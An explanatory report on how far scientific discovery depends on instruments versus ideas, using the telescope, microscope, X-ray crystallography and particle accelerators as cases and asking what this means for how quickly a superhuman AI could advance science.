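# How far scientific discovery depends on instruments, and whether a superhuman thinker could do without them

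## What it means for discovery to depend on instruments

A scientific instrument is a physical device that detects, measures or produces something human senses and hands cannot, such as a telescope, microscope, X-ray machine or particle accelerator. Scientists learned much of what they now know only after someone had built one of these devices. Nobody had seen a bacterium before there were microscopes. Historians and philosophers of science have long disputed how much of the credit belongs to the devices and how much to the people who worked out what to study with them.

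The dispute now matters in practice because several companies hope to build AI systems that reason better than any human scientist. This report uses "superhuman thinker" to mean a mind, artificial or not, that reasons much faster and better than any person but starts with today's data and equipment. If one of these companies built such a mind, would a shortage of ideas or of instruments hold up its science?

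In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines AI systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work at 10 to 100 times human speed, run in millions of copies and can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. Borrowing from economics, he asks "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?", and he expects the answer to differ from field to field. He thinks these systems would not solve every problem within days, because experiments and hardware take time, but he finds it just as implausible that such limits would leave them with almost nothing to add. He admits that his own answers are guesses.

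### Instruments, methods and ideas

The definition of an instrument given above is wider than the one metrologists (specialists in measurement) use. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines a measuring instrument as a device for making measurements. A particle detector fits that definition, but a particle accelerator arguably does not, because it produces the collisions that the detector records. Physicists nevertheless need the accelerator as much as the detector.

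A method is a systematic technique, physical or mathematical, that other people can reuse. Every instrument embodies a method, but not every method needs an instrument. Statistics, for example, can be done with a pencil. Some strong claims about instruments depend on blurring this distinction. Alexander Krauss, who studies how discoveries come about, is the most prominent current advocate of the view that tools drive science. In *Discovery tools*, Krauss (2026) defines methods and tools separately, then says that he will use the two words interchangeably for simplicity. In *Redefining the scientific method*, Krauss (2024) examined 761 major discoveries, including every Nobel Prize-winning one up to 2022, and concluded that "sophisticated methods or instruments" are a necessary condition of discovery in contemporary science. His list of such methods includes mathematics and statistics, and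 statistical methods figure in 62% of the discoveries. About 6% of the 761 involved no observation, including Roger Penrose's 1965 mathematical proof about black holes. The study therefore supports the claim that modern discoverers need techniques beyond unaided thought, which few people would deny, but it does not establish that they always need a device.

AI is a borderline case. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind calls AI "our newest instrument". That is fair as a metaphor, but in the stricter sense an AI model is a method, because it works on measurements that another device has already made.

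An idea is a guess, a question or a plan, and it may be wrong. A theory is a connected set of ideas that explains many observations and yields testable predictions. A discovery is a finding that evidence or proof has established well enough for other specialists to accept it. Krauss counts theoretical breakthroughs as discoveries. Instruments will look less important if a discovery is complete once a theorist has published the right theory than if it is complete only when somebody has detected what the theory describes. People who disagree about whether tools or ideas matter more are sometimes disagreeing about when a discovery is complete.

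### Signal, noise, resolution and sensitivity

A better instrument can have greater sensitivity, finer resolution, or both. Sensitivity is the weakest signal that an instrument can tell from noise, and resolution is the smallest detail it can separate. Suppose someone uses a phone at night to photograph a distant car on a straight road. The light from the headlamps is the signal, and the noise is a speckle of false bright dots that the phone's electronics produce even in total darkness. Sensitivity determines how far away the car can be before its lamps vanish into the speckle, and resolution determines how far away it can be before the two lamps blur into one. A camera can be good at one and poor at the other. Keeping the phone still for a ten-second exposure reveals fainter cars, because the light of the lamps adds up in the same place while the speckle averages out, but it does little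 to separate two lamps that the small lens has blurred together.

The gain from waiting has an exact form for many instruments. OIML (2022), the international body for legal metrology, gives a formula for devices that work out how much of an element a sample contains by counting pulses:

D = 3 √(B/t) / S

Here D is the smallest concentration the device can detect, B is the background in counts per second, t is the measuring time in seconds, and S is the number of extra counts per second that each unit of concentration produces. In t seconds the background produces about B × t counts, and that total varies randomly by about √(B × t). Dividing by t expresses this variation as a rate, √(B/t). A believable signal has to be three times this rate, and dividing that signal by S converts it into a concentration.

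In an invented example with a background of 100 counts per second and an S of 10, measuring for one second gives a detection limit of 3 units. Measuring for a hundred seconds lowers the limit to 0.3, and reaching 0.003 takes a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. A new device with ten times the S and the same background reaches 0.3 in one second. Longer measurement can therefore substitute for a better instrument, but each tenfold reduction in the limit takes a hundred times as long. Thought can also help, for instance if somebody works out where the background comes from and how to shield the device from it.

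Metrologists reserve "sensitivity" for S in the formula, the change in the reading for a given change in the thing measured, and the JCGM's entry on the detection limit discourages using the word for D. Most other scientists, and most journalists, mean something close to D when they call an instrument sensitive, and the example of the car uses the word in that looser sense.

### Three claims that people run together

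Saying that a discovery depended on an instrument can mean at least three things. The instrument may have been a precondition, meaning that nobody could have made the discovery without it. It may have been the trigger, meaning that its arrival soon led to the discovery. Or instruments may have been the pacing factor, meaning that their shortage set the speed of progress, and more of them would have brought the discovery forward by more than would more of any other input.

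*New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) traces the origins of more than 350 scientific fields, and all three claims appear in its summary. Krauss writes that the fields would not have been possible without new methods or tools (precondition), that new methods triggered them (trigger), and that the pace at which researchers create tools mainly determines the pace at which new fields open (pacing factor). His historical record is good evidence on the first two claims but weaker evidence on the third, because a study that starts from fields that did arise will tend to miss tools that existed for decades before anyone saw what they were useful for.

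A hypothetical museum owns a sealed wooden box that its staff may not open. They can weigh it, X-ray it, or just think about what it might hold. Thinking produces a long list of things that people used to keep in boxes. Weighing shortens the list by showing that the contents weigh two kilograms, but a brass clock and a brass ingot can both weigh that much, and more thought about the number won't tell them apart. An X-ray image will, because it shows either gears or a solid lump. The box holds a clock, and the staff need the X-ray machine to discover that.

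Now suppose that the museum has owned an X-ray machine for ten years and that the staff use it every week on paintings. Nobody has X-rayed the box, because it is catalogued as an ingot and everybody believes the catalogue. Then a new curator notices that the entry is in the handwriting of a clerk who was often wrong, so she X-rays the box that morning and finds gears. The machine was as necessary as before, but a better one would have saved her only a few minutes, whereas the same suspicion ten years earlier would have saved ten years. The instrument was a precondition for the discovery, but its timing depended on ideas. Nor was the machine the trigger, since it had been available for a decade without prompting anyone to examine the box.

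If the museum had instead had no X-ray machine, its staff might have argued about clocks and ingots for ten years, then bought a machine and settled the question the same afternoon. The machine would then have been the precondition, the trigger and the pacing factor at once. Most people probably have a case like this in mind when they say that instruments drive science.

An instrument can also trigger a discovery that was possible without it. Perhaps an old inventory in the museum's archive lists only one two-kilogram object that would fit the box, a clock. Anyone who had read the inventory could then have identified the contents with a pair of scales, though the X-ray revealed them first. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) argues that many supposedly lucky finds are "tool-triggered discoveries", which several researchers could have made once the tool was there. That may well be right, but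 it leaves open whether the finds could have been made more slowly without the tool.

### A test for the pacing factor

To find the pacing factor, we can estimate how much sooner a discovery would come if the people working on it had an extra year to think, with the same data and equipment. We can then estimate how much sooner it would come if they instead had a better device and no extra year. Whichever change brings the discovery forward more points to the pacing factor.

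Let T(h, k) be the date of the discovery when researchers have done h years of thinking with equipment k, and let k′ be better equipment. The test compares how much sooner the discovery comes with one more year of thinking, T(h, k) − T(h + 1, k), to how much sooner it comes with the better equipment, T(h, k) − T(h, k′). If a device is a precondition for the discovery, T is infinite without it, however large h becomes.

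A year of thought and "a better device" are hard to compare because they have no common unit, and a year of one person's attention is small next to a new accelerator. One solution is to compare what the same money would buy. For a superhuman thinker, whose one abundant resource is thought, it is better to let h grow very large and see whether T keeps falling. If T stops falling at some point and only new equipment can lower it further, then instruments limit the pace of discovery. Amodei uses the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" for the same idea, by analogy with an air force that gains little from hiring pilots once it has run out of planes. Economists' models of how far AI could speed up research build on comparisons of this sort.

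Amodei gives an example for each side. He writes that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and that it is not clear they would do drastically better if they were superintelligent. His opposite example is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that biologists adapted from the immune system of bacteria. He writes that the bacterial system had been known since the 1980s, but that it took another 25 years for anyone to realise it could serve as a general editing tool. This example is less clear-cut than he suggests, because laboratory work accounts for part of the 25 years. In the 1980s biologists knew only of a puzzling repeated pattern in bacterial DNA, and the experiments that tied it to immunity came in the 2000s.

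A more recent case shows how hard the test can be to apply. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team took most of a decade to work out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), he then described the problem to the company's AI system Co-Scientist, which had no access to his unpublished result. Within two days it returned five possible explanations and ranked his first. *Conjecture Machines* concludes that having this explanation at the start would have saved the team years. If so, the lack of the right idea slowed them for at least part of that decade. But Penadés already knew the answer when he described the problem, which may have helped him ask a better question than he could have ten years earlier, and Google DeepMind has a product to promote. The team would also still have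 had to run the experiments that showed the explanation to be true, so Co-Scientist could have saved them only the time they spent looking for it.

A thinker can also work on building new instruments. Amodei makes this exception for particle physics, where a superintelligence might speed up the construction of a bigger accelerator, and he expects intelligence to run into many obstacles at first and find ways around more of them over time. The test therefore needs a time limit. Equipment is close to fixed over one year, but over thirty years it is partly a product of thought, and the question becomes how quickly anyone, however clever, can design a new device, build it and get it working.

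### Why the answer matters for superhuman AI

Some people fear that whoever first controls superhuman AI would gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that no rival could catch up or resist. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's warning that a "country of geniuses in a data center" might be the most serious national security threat in a century. How far and how fast such a lead could grow depends heavily on what sets the pace of discovery.

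If ideas set the pace of discovery, a lead over rivals could grow quickly and out of sight. In six months, each copy of an AI thinking at 10 to 100 times human speed would do 5 to 50 years of human thinking, all inside a computer. If new instruments set the pace, most of that thinking has to wait for them to be built. Large machines need sites, suppliers and staff, so rivals can often see them going up and have time to build their own.

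Another reason to doubt that a superhuman thinker would gain a runaway lead is unrelated to instruments. Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, discusses the conjecture that intelligence is a "conversion ratio" with an upper limit, so a mind near the limit would gain little by getting smarter. Even if the conjecture is true, machines would still have the advantages of speed and memory.

So far, the evidence suggests that some fields depend on instruments more than others. Google DeepMind says that AI agents have made hypotheses easy to produce while testing them remains slow, and that in much of science "the lab sets the pace". It treats mathematics and computer science as exceptions because a computer can do the checking. When mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems in February 2026, the company's system Aletheia solved six of them within the one-week limit, without a laboratory.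 This matters for the argument about decisive advantage because a lead does not have to cover all of science. A thinker that could not advance in particle physics without an accelerator could still get far ahead in writing software or breaking into it, which might threaten a rival more than a discovery in particle physics would.

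## How the telescope, the microscope, X-ray crystallography and the accelerator opened new subjects

The telescope, the microscope, the X-ray camera and the particle accelerator are all limited by diffraction, the spreading of waves as they pass through an opening or around an obstacle. This spreading blurs fine detail. A wider opening or a shorter wavelength reduces the blur, so these instruments improved partly because people found ways to get one or the other. People often disagreed for years about what the new images meant.

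### The telescope and the order of the planets

Hans Lipperhey, a Dutch craftsman, built the first rudimentary telescope in October 1608, according to Museo Galileo's *Telescope*. Galileo Galilei began making his own the next year. *The Astronomical Messenger*, his report of March 1610, describes a first attempt that made things look three times nearer and a later one that made them look more than thirty times nearer.

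A telescope of Galileo's kind has a convex lens at the front, the objective, which bends light from a distant object towards a focus. Just before the rays meet, a concave lens, the eyepiece, makes them parallel again. They enter the eye at a steeper angle than they would without the telescope, so the object looks bigger. The magnification is the focal length of the objective divided by that of the eyepiece. IMSS's *Galileo's telescope*, a catalogue entry from the Florence museum that keeps one of the originals, gives 980 mm for the objective and 47.5 mm for the eyepiece (a nineteenth-century replacement), a magnification of about 21.

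Magnification alone doesn't help much, because enlarging a blurred image only produces a bigger blur. What matters more is the diameter D of the opening that lets in the light. The amount of light a telescope gathers grows as the square of D, and the smallest angle it can resolve is

θ = 1.22 λ / D

where λ is the wavelength and θ is in radians. Diffraction turns the image of a star into a small disc with faint rings around it, and 1.22 λ/D is the angle from the centre of the disc to the first dark ring. Physicists count two stars as just separate when the centre of one disc falls on the first dark ring of the other.

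*Circular Apertures and Resolution*, by Ling, Sanny and Moebs, gives the eye's resolution limit as 2.24 × 10⁻⁴ radians, or about 46 arcseconds, for green light of 550 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and a pupil 3 mm wide. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and the full Moon is about 1,800 arcseconds wide. The lens in the Florence telescope is 37 mm across, but only the middle 15 mm lets light through, probably because the outer part of the glass focused badly. For a 15 mm opening, the formula gives a limit of about 9 arcseconds, one-fifth of the eye's.

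The same lens also made fainter things visible. *Tools of an Astronomer*, an online course text, assumes a pupil 6 mm wide in the dark, so a telescope with a 15 mm opening gathers (15/6)², or about six times, as much light. If stars filled space evenly, an observer with that telescope would see two and a half times as far, into a volume about sixteen times as large. Galileo reported more than ten times as many stars as anyone had seen before, and the astronomer Johannes Kepler wrote of ten or perhaps twenty times. The telescope also settled an old dispute about the Milky Way by showing that it consists of stars too faint for the eye to see individually.

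The larger dispute concerned the planets. In the system of the second-century astronomer Ptolemy, everything circled a stationary Earth. Nicolaus Copernicus argued in 1543 that the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Tycho Brahe, a Danish astronomer, later proposed a compromise in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun and the Moon circle a stationary Earth.

In January 1610 Galileo saw small "stars" beside Jupiter through his telescope, and by charting them night after night he found that four of them travelled with the planet. He recorded some of them more than 10 arcminutes from Jupiter, over ten times the smallest separation the eye can resolve, so they would probably be visible without a telescope if Jupiter's glare did not hide them. Critics of Copernicus had asked how the Earth could travel round the Sun without leaving the Moon behind. The discovery showed that a moving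 planet could keep its moons, since everyone agreed that Jupiter moved. It also refuted the rule that everything in the heavens circles the Earth, although a determined follower of Ptolemy could have accepted four exceptions and still held that the planets circle the Earth.

Cabinet's *The phases of Venus, 1610-23*, a teaching resource from Oxford, explains that Ptolemy kept Venus roughly between the Earth and the Sun at all times, so its lit side would mostly face away from us and we would never see more than a narrow crescent. Late in 1610 Galileo watched Venus change from a small round disc to a half disc and then to a crescent about five times as wide. Venus could look small and round only if it passed behind the Sun, so it had to circle the Sun. Nobody could have seen this without a telescope, since even at its nearest Venus is only about an arcminute wide. But Galileo already expected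 the result, and wrote that he had observed Venus in order to grasp with his senses "an idea which I was entertaining as certain".

The phases of Venus fit Tycho's system as well as Copernicus's. Redrawing Copernicus's system with the Earth fixed instead of the Sun changes which bodies move, but all the distances and angles between the Sun, Venus and the Earth stay the same. A telescope aimed at the planets can measure only those distances and angles, so a better telescope aimed at Venus would not have helped decide between the two systems. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available data fit several incompatible theories.

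If the Earth circles the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over a year, an effect called parallax, but nobody could detect it. Copernicans replied that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. Tycho objected that the brighter stars look an arcminute or more wide to the naked eye, so at such distances they would have to be about as big as the Earth's orbit.

*Riccioli Measures the Stars* (Graney, 2010) argues that the telescope strengthened Tycho's objection to a moving Earth, because a small telescope shows stars as round discs. Many historians have written that it disposed of the objection by showing the stars as points. Giovanni Battista Riccioli, a Jesuit astronomer, measured the discs for a book published in 1651 by comparing them with drawings of Jupiter, and he put the width of Sirius at 18 arcseconds. At the distances that Copernicans needed, the stars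 came out thousands to tens of thousands of times as wide as the Earth, whereas if the Earth stood still, none had to be more than 18 times as wide.

Diffraction had produced the discs. Graney thinks Riccioli covered his lens except for a hole about half an inch across. With a hole that size, the formula puts the first dark ring about 11 arcseconds from the centre, so even a point of light could have looked up to 22 arcseconds wide. The width Riccioli measured for Sirius came from his telescope. *Of Mites and Men* (2018) notes that the star-size objection was one of the two arguments Riccioli thought decisive, and that it was finally answered by the discovery that telescope optics creates the apparent sizes of stars. The physicist George Airy gave the full theory only in 1835.

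Some doubt that Tycho's system was ever a serious contender. Vanin (2026), in *The Tychonic System*, calls it implausible and disputes much of Graney's work, including the claim that Galileo gave real diameters for the stars. Vanin reads Galileo as giving only upper limits. Vanin also quotes Robert Hooke, the English experimenter, who wrote in the 1670s that "the more knowing and judicious" had adopted Copernicus. If Vanin is right, good judges chose correctly on grounds such as simplicity, well before any instrument could detect the Earth's motion, which would count in favour of reasoning. But Riccioli, also a careful observer, reasoned from the best measurements he had to the opposite answer.

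Saturn misled Galileo in a similar way. He saw a large body with a smaller one almost touching it on each side, and he announced that the planet was three stars. Marzoa and Vallmitjana (2024), in *Dealing with telescope magnification and resolution*, describe how their students recreated the observation with a photograph of Saturn placed 18 metres away. Seeing the gap between the planet and its ring in that photograph takes a resolution of 3.78 arcseconds. In theory a 50 mm lens can resolve 2.75 arcseconds, which is enough, but a 25 mm lens can resolve only 5.53. Galileo's 15 mm opening resolved even less detail. Christiaan Huygens solved the puzzle in 1655 with a better telescope that magnified up to 50 times. Galileo had seen the companions vanish in 1612, which happens when the ring is edge-on to us. A correct guess about a ring would have explained both the companions and their disappearance.

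### The microscope and the first microbes

The earliest microscopes that mattered to biology had a single tiny lens, which the user held close to the eye. *The discovery of microorganisms by Robert Hooke and Antoni Van Leeuwenhoek* (2004) gives their magnification as 25 to 250 times. At reading distance, a person with good eyesight can separate points about a tenth of a millimetre apart, so a bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long must be magnified some 50 times to be visible. The weakest of these microscopes would not have made it visible, while the strongest would have made it look half a millimetre long.

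Before the microscope, few people had suspected that water was full of living things, so there was hardly any dispute to settle. Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch draper, reported them to the Royal Society in London in a letter of 9 October 1676, after looking at water in which he had soaked spices. *The Royal Society published part of Leeuwenhoek's Letter L-040*, a page on the website Lens on Leeuwenhoek, records that the Society printed less than half of the letter in March 1677. At about the same time the botanist Nehemiah Grew tried to find the little animals and failed, but Hooke succeeded six months later.

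After that, progress nearly stopped for more than 150 years. Lane (2015) explains in *The unseen world* that later scientists could not match the resolution and clarity of Leeuwenhoek's microscopes, so they doubted or dismissed his discoveries. Biologists in general did not have microscopes that could show bacteria until the nineteenth century, when opticians learned to make good lenses in quantity.

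Biologists also lacked ideas, because seeing microbes did not reveal what they do. Only in the second half of the nineteenth century did Louis Pasteur, Robert Koch and others show that microbes cause fermentation, decay and many diseases. Pasteur's best-known experiment used broth in flasks with long curved necks, which let in air but trapped the dust that carried microbes. The broth stayed clear until he broke the neck or tipped the flask. He did not need a better lens for this, and Lazzaro Spallanzani had come close to the same result with sealed flasks in the 1760s. A superhuman thinker in 1700, with Leeuwenhoek's letters and some glassware, might have avoided much of the delay.

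Ernst Abbe, a German physicist who worked with the lens maker Carl Zeiss, published the limit of the light microscope in 1873. Suppose a specimen consists of fine lines a distance d apart. The lines diffract light to the side, and the closer together they are, the larger the angle. To form an image of the lines, the lens has to catch at least two beams, for instance the one that goes straight through and one that the lines have diffracted. If the light arrives at a slant, the direct beam can enter at one edge of the lens and the diffracted beam at the opposite edge. The finest spacing for which this works is

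d = λ / (2 NA)

The numerical aperture, NA, equals n sin α, where α is half the angle of the cone of light that the lens accepts and n is the refractive index of the material between the lens and the specimen (1 for air, about 1.5 for oil). Good oil lenses reach an NA of about 1.4, so the limit for green light is 550/2.8, or about 200 nanometres. Ling and colleagues derive a similar limit from the rule for two stars, with 0.61 in place of one half, which gives about 240 nanometres. Most bacteria are several times larger than this, but most viruses are smaller, so better polishing would not have made them visible in an ordinary light microscope.

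Electron microscopes can show finer detail than light microscopes because electrons have a much shorter wavelength. In quantum physics, every moving particle has a wavelength that shrinks as its momentum grows. Electrons accelerated through 100,000 volts have a wavelength of about 0.0037 nanometres, roughly 150,000 times shorter than that of green light. Magnetic lenses focus electrons badly, so their numerical aperture is only about 0.01, but Abbe's formula still gives a resolution of 0.19 nanometres, about the distance between neighbouring atoms in a metal. The electrons need a vacuum and a very thin specimen, so biologists cannot normally use them to watch living things.

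Ernst Ruska built the electron microscope with Max Knoll as a young engineer in Berlin. Krauss dates it to 1933 and presents it as a way round the resolution limit of visible light, but Ruska recalled in his Nobel lecture that he had started without knowing that electrons had a wavelength. He was disappointed to hear that waves would limit his microscope too, until he worked out how short the electrons' wavelength was.

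A later method got round Abbe's limit without shortening the wavelength. Biologists attach fluorescent molecules to a specimen and arrange for only a few of them to glow at any moment. Each one still makes a blurred spot some 200 nanometres wide, but if it is the only molecule glowing there, the centre of the spot gives its position. With N photons the error in that position shrinks by a factor of about √N, so 10,000 photons locate the molecule to within about 2 nanometres. Repeating this for thousands of molecules builds up a sharp picture. The inventors of the method won the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The barrier had looked like a law of nature, and they got past it by noticing that Abbe's argument assumes the whole specimen shines at once, though they also needed lasers, special dyes and sensitive cameras.

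### X-rays, proteins and DNA

Atoms in a molecule are roughly 0.1 nanometres apart, far too close for visible light to resolve. X-rays have about the right wavelength, but no ordinary lens can focus them, so crystallographers calculate the image from the way the X-rays scatter.

In 1912 physicists still disagreed about whether X-rays were waves or streams of particles, and they had good evidence, but no proof, that atoms in a crystal form a regular lattice. Max von Laue realized that if X-rays were waves and crystals were lattices, a crystal should split a beam of X-rays into a pattern of spots. His colleagues in Munich tried it with an X-ray tube, a small crystal and a photographic plate, and the spots appeared. This inexpensive experiment answered both questions, but it took Laue's idea to see that it would.

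Lawrence Bragg, then a student of 22, found the simple rule behind the spots later that year. Imagine the crystal as a stack of flat layers of atoms a distance d apart, with X-rays glancing off them at an angle θ. A ray that reflects from the second layer travels farther than one that reflects from the first, by d sin θ on the way in and the same on the way out. The two rays reinforce each other only if the extra distance is a whole number n of wavelengths:

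nλ = 2d sin θ

The layers of atoms in table salt are 0.282 nanometres apart. A copper target emits X-rays with a wavelength of 0.154 nanometres, for which the formula gives sin θ = 0.273 and a first reflection at about 16 degrees. Since sin θ cannot exceed 1, the smallest spacing that can produce a spot is λ/2, or 0.077 nanometres. This is half the length of an ordinary bond between two carbon atoms, which is fine enough to separate them.

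The positions of the spots give the size and shape of the unit cell, the small box of atoms that repeats throughout the crystal. The arrangement of atoms inside the box is harder to find. Each spot corresponds to a wave of electron density running through the crystal, and adding all the waves together gives a map of where the electrons are. Along one direction the sum is

ρ(x) = F₁ cos(2πx − φ₁) + F₂ cos(4πx − φ₂) + …

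Here x is the position within the box, F is the height of each wave, and φ is its phase, which sets where the crests fall. The brightness of a spot gives F, but the film does not record φ. The same photograph, with two equally strong spots, could therefore come from a box holding one atom or two. If both waves have a crest in the middle of the box, they add up to a single tall peak there, which indicates one atom. If the second wave has a trough there instead, they add up to two lower peaks about two-fifths of a box apart, which indicate two atoms.

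This "phase problem" leaves much of the work to reasoning. Crystallographers can guess a structure, calculate the spots it would produce and compare them with the photograph. They can also attach a heavy atom such as mercury to each molecule and deduce the phases from how the spots change. Max Perutz showed in 1953 that this would work for the blood protein haemoglobin. For small molecules, mathematicians found ways to calculate the phases from the brightness of the spots alone, using the fact that electron density is never negative.

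Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, excelled at the guessing approach. By the late 1940s chemists knew that a protein is a long chain of amino acids but not how the chain folds. Pauling's colleagues, led by Robert Corey, had spent years using X-rays to measure the bond lengths and angles in single amino acids and other small molecules. Pauling also knew from chemical theory that the link between neighboring amino acids must be flat. In 1948, ill in bed in Oxford, he drew a chain with these dimensions on paper and folded it until hydrogen atoms on one part of the chain could bond to oxygen atoms farther along. This gave him the alpha helix, a spiral with about 3.6 amino acids per turn.

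Pauling's protein helix should have repeated every 0.54 nanometres, but X-ray photographs of hair had a strong spot that pointed to 0.51, and he held back from publishing until 1951. In Cambridge, Bragg, Perutz and John Kendrew had meanwhile used similar data to list possible folds. They missed the right one, partly because they assumed a whole number of amino acids per turn and partly because they let the link between amino acids twist. When Perutz read Pauling's paper, he realised that the helix should also produce a spot for the 0.15-nanometre step from one amino acid to the next. Nobody had reported one because the usual arrangement of fibre and film could not catch it. Perutz tilted a horse hair in the beam and found the spot. The 0.51 measurement was later explained by the way the helices in hair coil around one another.

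Perutz could have taken that photograph years earlier if he had known where to look, and his group in Cambridge had better access to protein data than Pauling did. By the test for the pacing factor, an extra year of good thinking would have brought the discovery forward, but a better X-ray machine would not have. Still, Pauling's paper model worked because X-ray measurements had already supplied the dimensions of its parts.

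Pauling tried the same approach on DNA and failed. In February 1953 he and Corey published a paper proposing three intertwined strands, with the phosphate groups packed in the middle and the bases, the four chemical units that vary along the strand, pointing outwards. His best X-ray photographs were old and poor, and they mixed the patterns of two forms of DNA that exist at different humidities. He also made a mistake he could have caught without better images. In water the phosphate groups carry negative charges and repel one another, so a core full of them would fly apart. Pauling avoided this by giving each group an extra hydrogen atom, which in effect meant that his DNA was not an acid.

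James Watson and Francis Crick in Cambridge had made much the same error in 1951, with three strands and the phosphates inside. Luckily for them, Rosalind Franklin of King's College London told them it was wrong. By early 1953 they also had her measurements, without her knowledge. Franklin had learned to separate the two forms of DNA, and in May 1952 she and her student Raymond Gosling had taken a very clear photograph of the wetter one. It had a cross of spots, which is characteristic of a helix, and the spacings gave a full turn every 3.4 nanometres and one base every 0.34, so ten to a turn. A report by her group also described a symmetry from which Crick inferred that two strands ran in opposite directions.

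Working out the structure of DNA took more than Franklin's data. Chemists had found that DNA contains equal amounts of the bases adenine and thymine, and of guanine and cytosine, but had not explained why. Watson, playing with cardboard cut-outs of the bases, noticed that an adenine–thymine pair has the same outline as a guanine–cytosine pair, so either could fit between two strands. He succeeded only after a colleague, Jerry Donohue, told him that the textbooks drew the bases with hydrogen atoms in the wrong places.

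Pauling's two attempts roughly amount to a controlled experiment in which the same mind succeeded with good data and failed with bad, though he also spent far less time on DNA and worked in a hurry. A more careful thinker would have rejected his three-stranded model on chemical grounds alone. It is harder to say whether such a thinker could have found the double helix without Franklin's photographs, from the base ratios and the known shapes of the parts. Many structures would have remained possible, and the measurements ruled most of them out at once.

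### The accelerator and the inside of the proton

An accelerator uses electric fields to push charged particles, usually electrons or protons, to high energy. An electron or proton accelerated through one volt gains one electronvolt (eV). Some machines push the particles along a straight line, and others use magnets to bend their paths so that they pass through the same fields repeatedly, as in the cyclotron that Ernest Lawrence conceived in 1929. Physicists aim the beam at a target or another beam and record what flies out.

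The limit follows from the wavelength of the particles. At very high energy it is close to hc/E, where h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light, so probing a distance λ takes an energy of about

E ≈ hc / λ

The product hc is 1.24 × 10⁻⁶ electronvolt-metres, so resolving a distance of 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about a thousandth of the width of a proton, takes about 1.2 TeV (1.2 × 10¹² eV). Physicists often leave out a factor of 2π, which lowers the figure to 0.2 TeV. Resolving a distance ten times smaller takes ten times the energy.

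The collision has to supply that energy. When a fast proton hits a stationary one, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, and the energy available to make anything new grows only as the square root of the beam energy. Making 1.2 TeV available this way would take a beam of around 800 TeV. Far less energy is lost when two beams meet head-on, so physicists built the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva to crash protons of several TeV into each other. They found the Higgs boson there.

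In the 1950s Robert Hofstadter at Stanford University scattered electrons off protons and found that the proton has a radius of a little under 10⁻¹⁵ metres, rather than being a point. Its electric charge seemed to be spread smoothly through it. In 1964 Murray Gell-Mann and George Zweig independently proposed that protons consist of three smaller particles, which Gell-Mann named quarks. Hardly anyone took this literally, because quarks would have to carry a third or two-thirds of an electron's charge, and nobody had ever seen such a particle. Many theorists regarded quarks as a bookkeeping device, and some thought it was a mistake to ask what a proton consists of, because all such particles were equally made of one another.

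The new three-kilometre linear accelerator at Stanford could give electrons energies of up to about 20 GeV (a GeV is a billion eV). At 20 GeV an electron's wavelength is about 0.06 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, less than a tenth of the proton's radius. Jerome Friedman, Henry Kendall, Richard Taylor and their colleagues fired the electrons at liquid hydrogen, whose nuclei are protons, and counted those that came out at angles of 6 and 10 degrees. They measured each electron's remaining energy from how far a magnet bent its path.

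Two numbers describe such a collision. One is the energy ν that the electron loses. The other, Q², measures how hard it gets knocked sideways, and equals 4EE′ sin²(θ/2), where E and E′ are the electron's energies before and after and θ is the angle. If the electron has bounced off one small, hard piece inside the proton, the fraction of the proton's momentum that this piece carried is

x = Q² / (2Mν)

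where M is the proton's mass, 0.938 GeV. Take an electron that arrives with 16 GeV and leaves at 10 degrees with 8 GeV. Then Q² is about 3.9, ν is 8 and x is about 0.26, so it would have hit a piece that carried about a quarter of the proton's momentum.

If the proton had been soft all the way through, violent collisions would have become very rare as Q² increased. The data that the team presented in 1968 showed far more of them than that. Once the physicists had divided out the known rate for scattering off a point, the result depended almost entirely on x and hardly at all on Q². The pieces inside the proton looked the same at higher Q², which suggested that they had no size the electrons could detect. Ernest Rutherford had reasoned the same way in 1911, when he concluded that atoms have a small, hard nucleus because a few particles had bounced back from a thin gold foil.

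The theorist James Bjorken had predicted the pattern before the team measured it, but few of the experimenters could follow his abstract mathematics. Richard Feynman supplied the simple picture of hard pieces, which he called partons, around the time he visited Stanford in the summer of 1968. It took further experiments to establish that the pieces were quarks. Measurements at Stanford showed that they had the spin that quarks should have. A comparison with experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which used neutrinos instead of electrons, confirmed the fractional charges.

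It was still a puzzle that the pieces behaved as if they were almost free when an electron hit them, yet no collision ever knocked one out. In 1973 David Gross and Frank Wilczek, and separately David Politzer, calculated that in a certain kind of theory the force between quarks grows weaker as they come closer together, so it is weak inside the proton and strong when they are pulled apart. The calculation needed no new instrument, but the Stanford results had prompted Gross to attempt it. He recalled in his Nobel lecture that he had hoped to rule out all quantum field theories, the broad family to which this theory belongs, as accounts of the force between quarks. He had expected to do so by proving that the force never weakens in this way in any of them, but the calculation showed that in this kind of theory it does.

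## Phenomena that instruments revealed before anyone was looking for them

James Bjorken had predicted the pattern that the Stanford physicists found, but other instruments have revealed things that no theorist had predicted. A phenomenon is unanticipated if nobody had published a reason to expect it before it was first detected.

Some discoveries that look unanticipated had been predicted or recorded earlier. A theorist may have predicted the phenomenon years before, but nobody went looking for it, and the people who stumbled on it had never heard of the prediction. Or observers may have already recorded it and mistaken it for an equipment fault or something familiar. In either case a better thinker might have made the discovery sooner, but would have had much less to work with if nobody had predicted or recorded the phenomenon.

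Such finds are usually called "serendipity", but the word also covers finding by accident what one was looking for. *Modelling serendipity in a computational context (2014)* quotes the sociologist Robert Merton, who used it for the observation of "an unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum", where "strategic" means that it leads to a new theory or extends an old one. But Yaqub (2016) includes Louis Daguerre among the cases people call serendipitous. Daguerre had spent years trying to produce photographs on silver plates, and he succeeded when fumes from a spilled jar of mercury happened to develop a plate in his cupboard.

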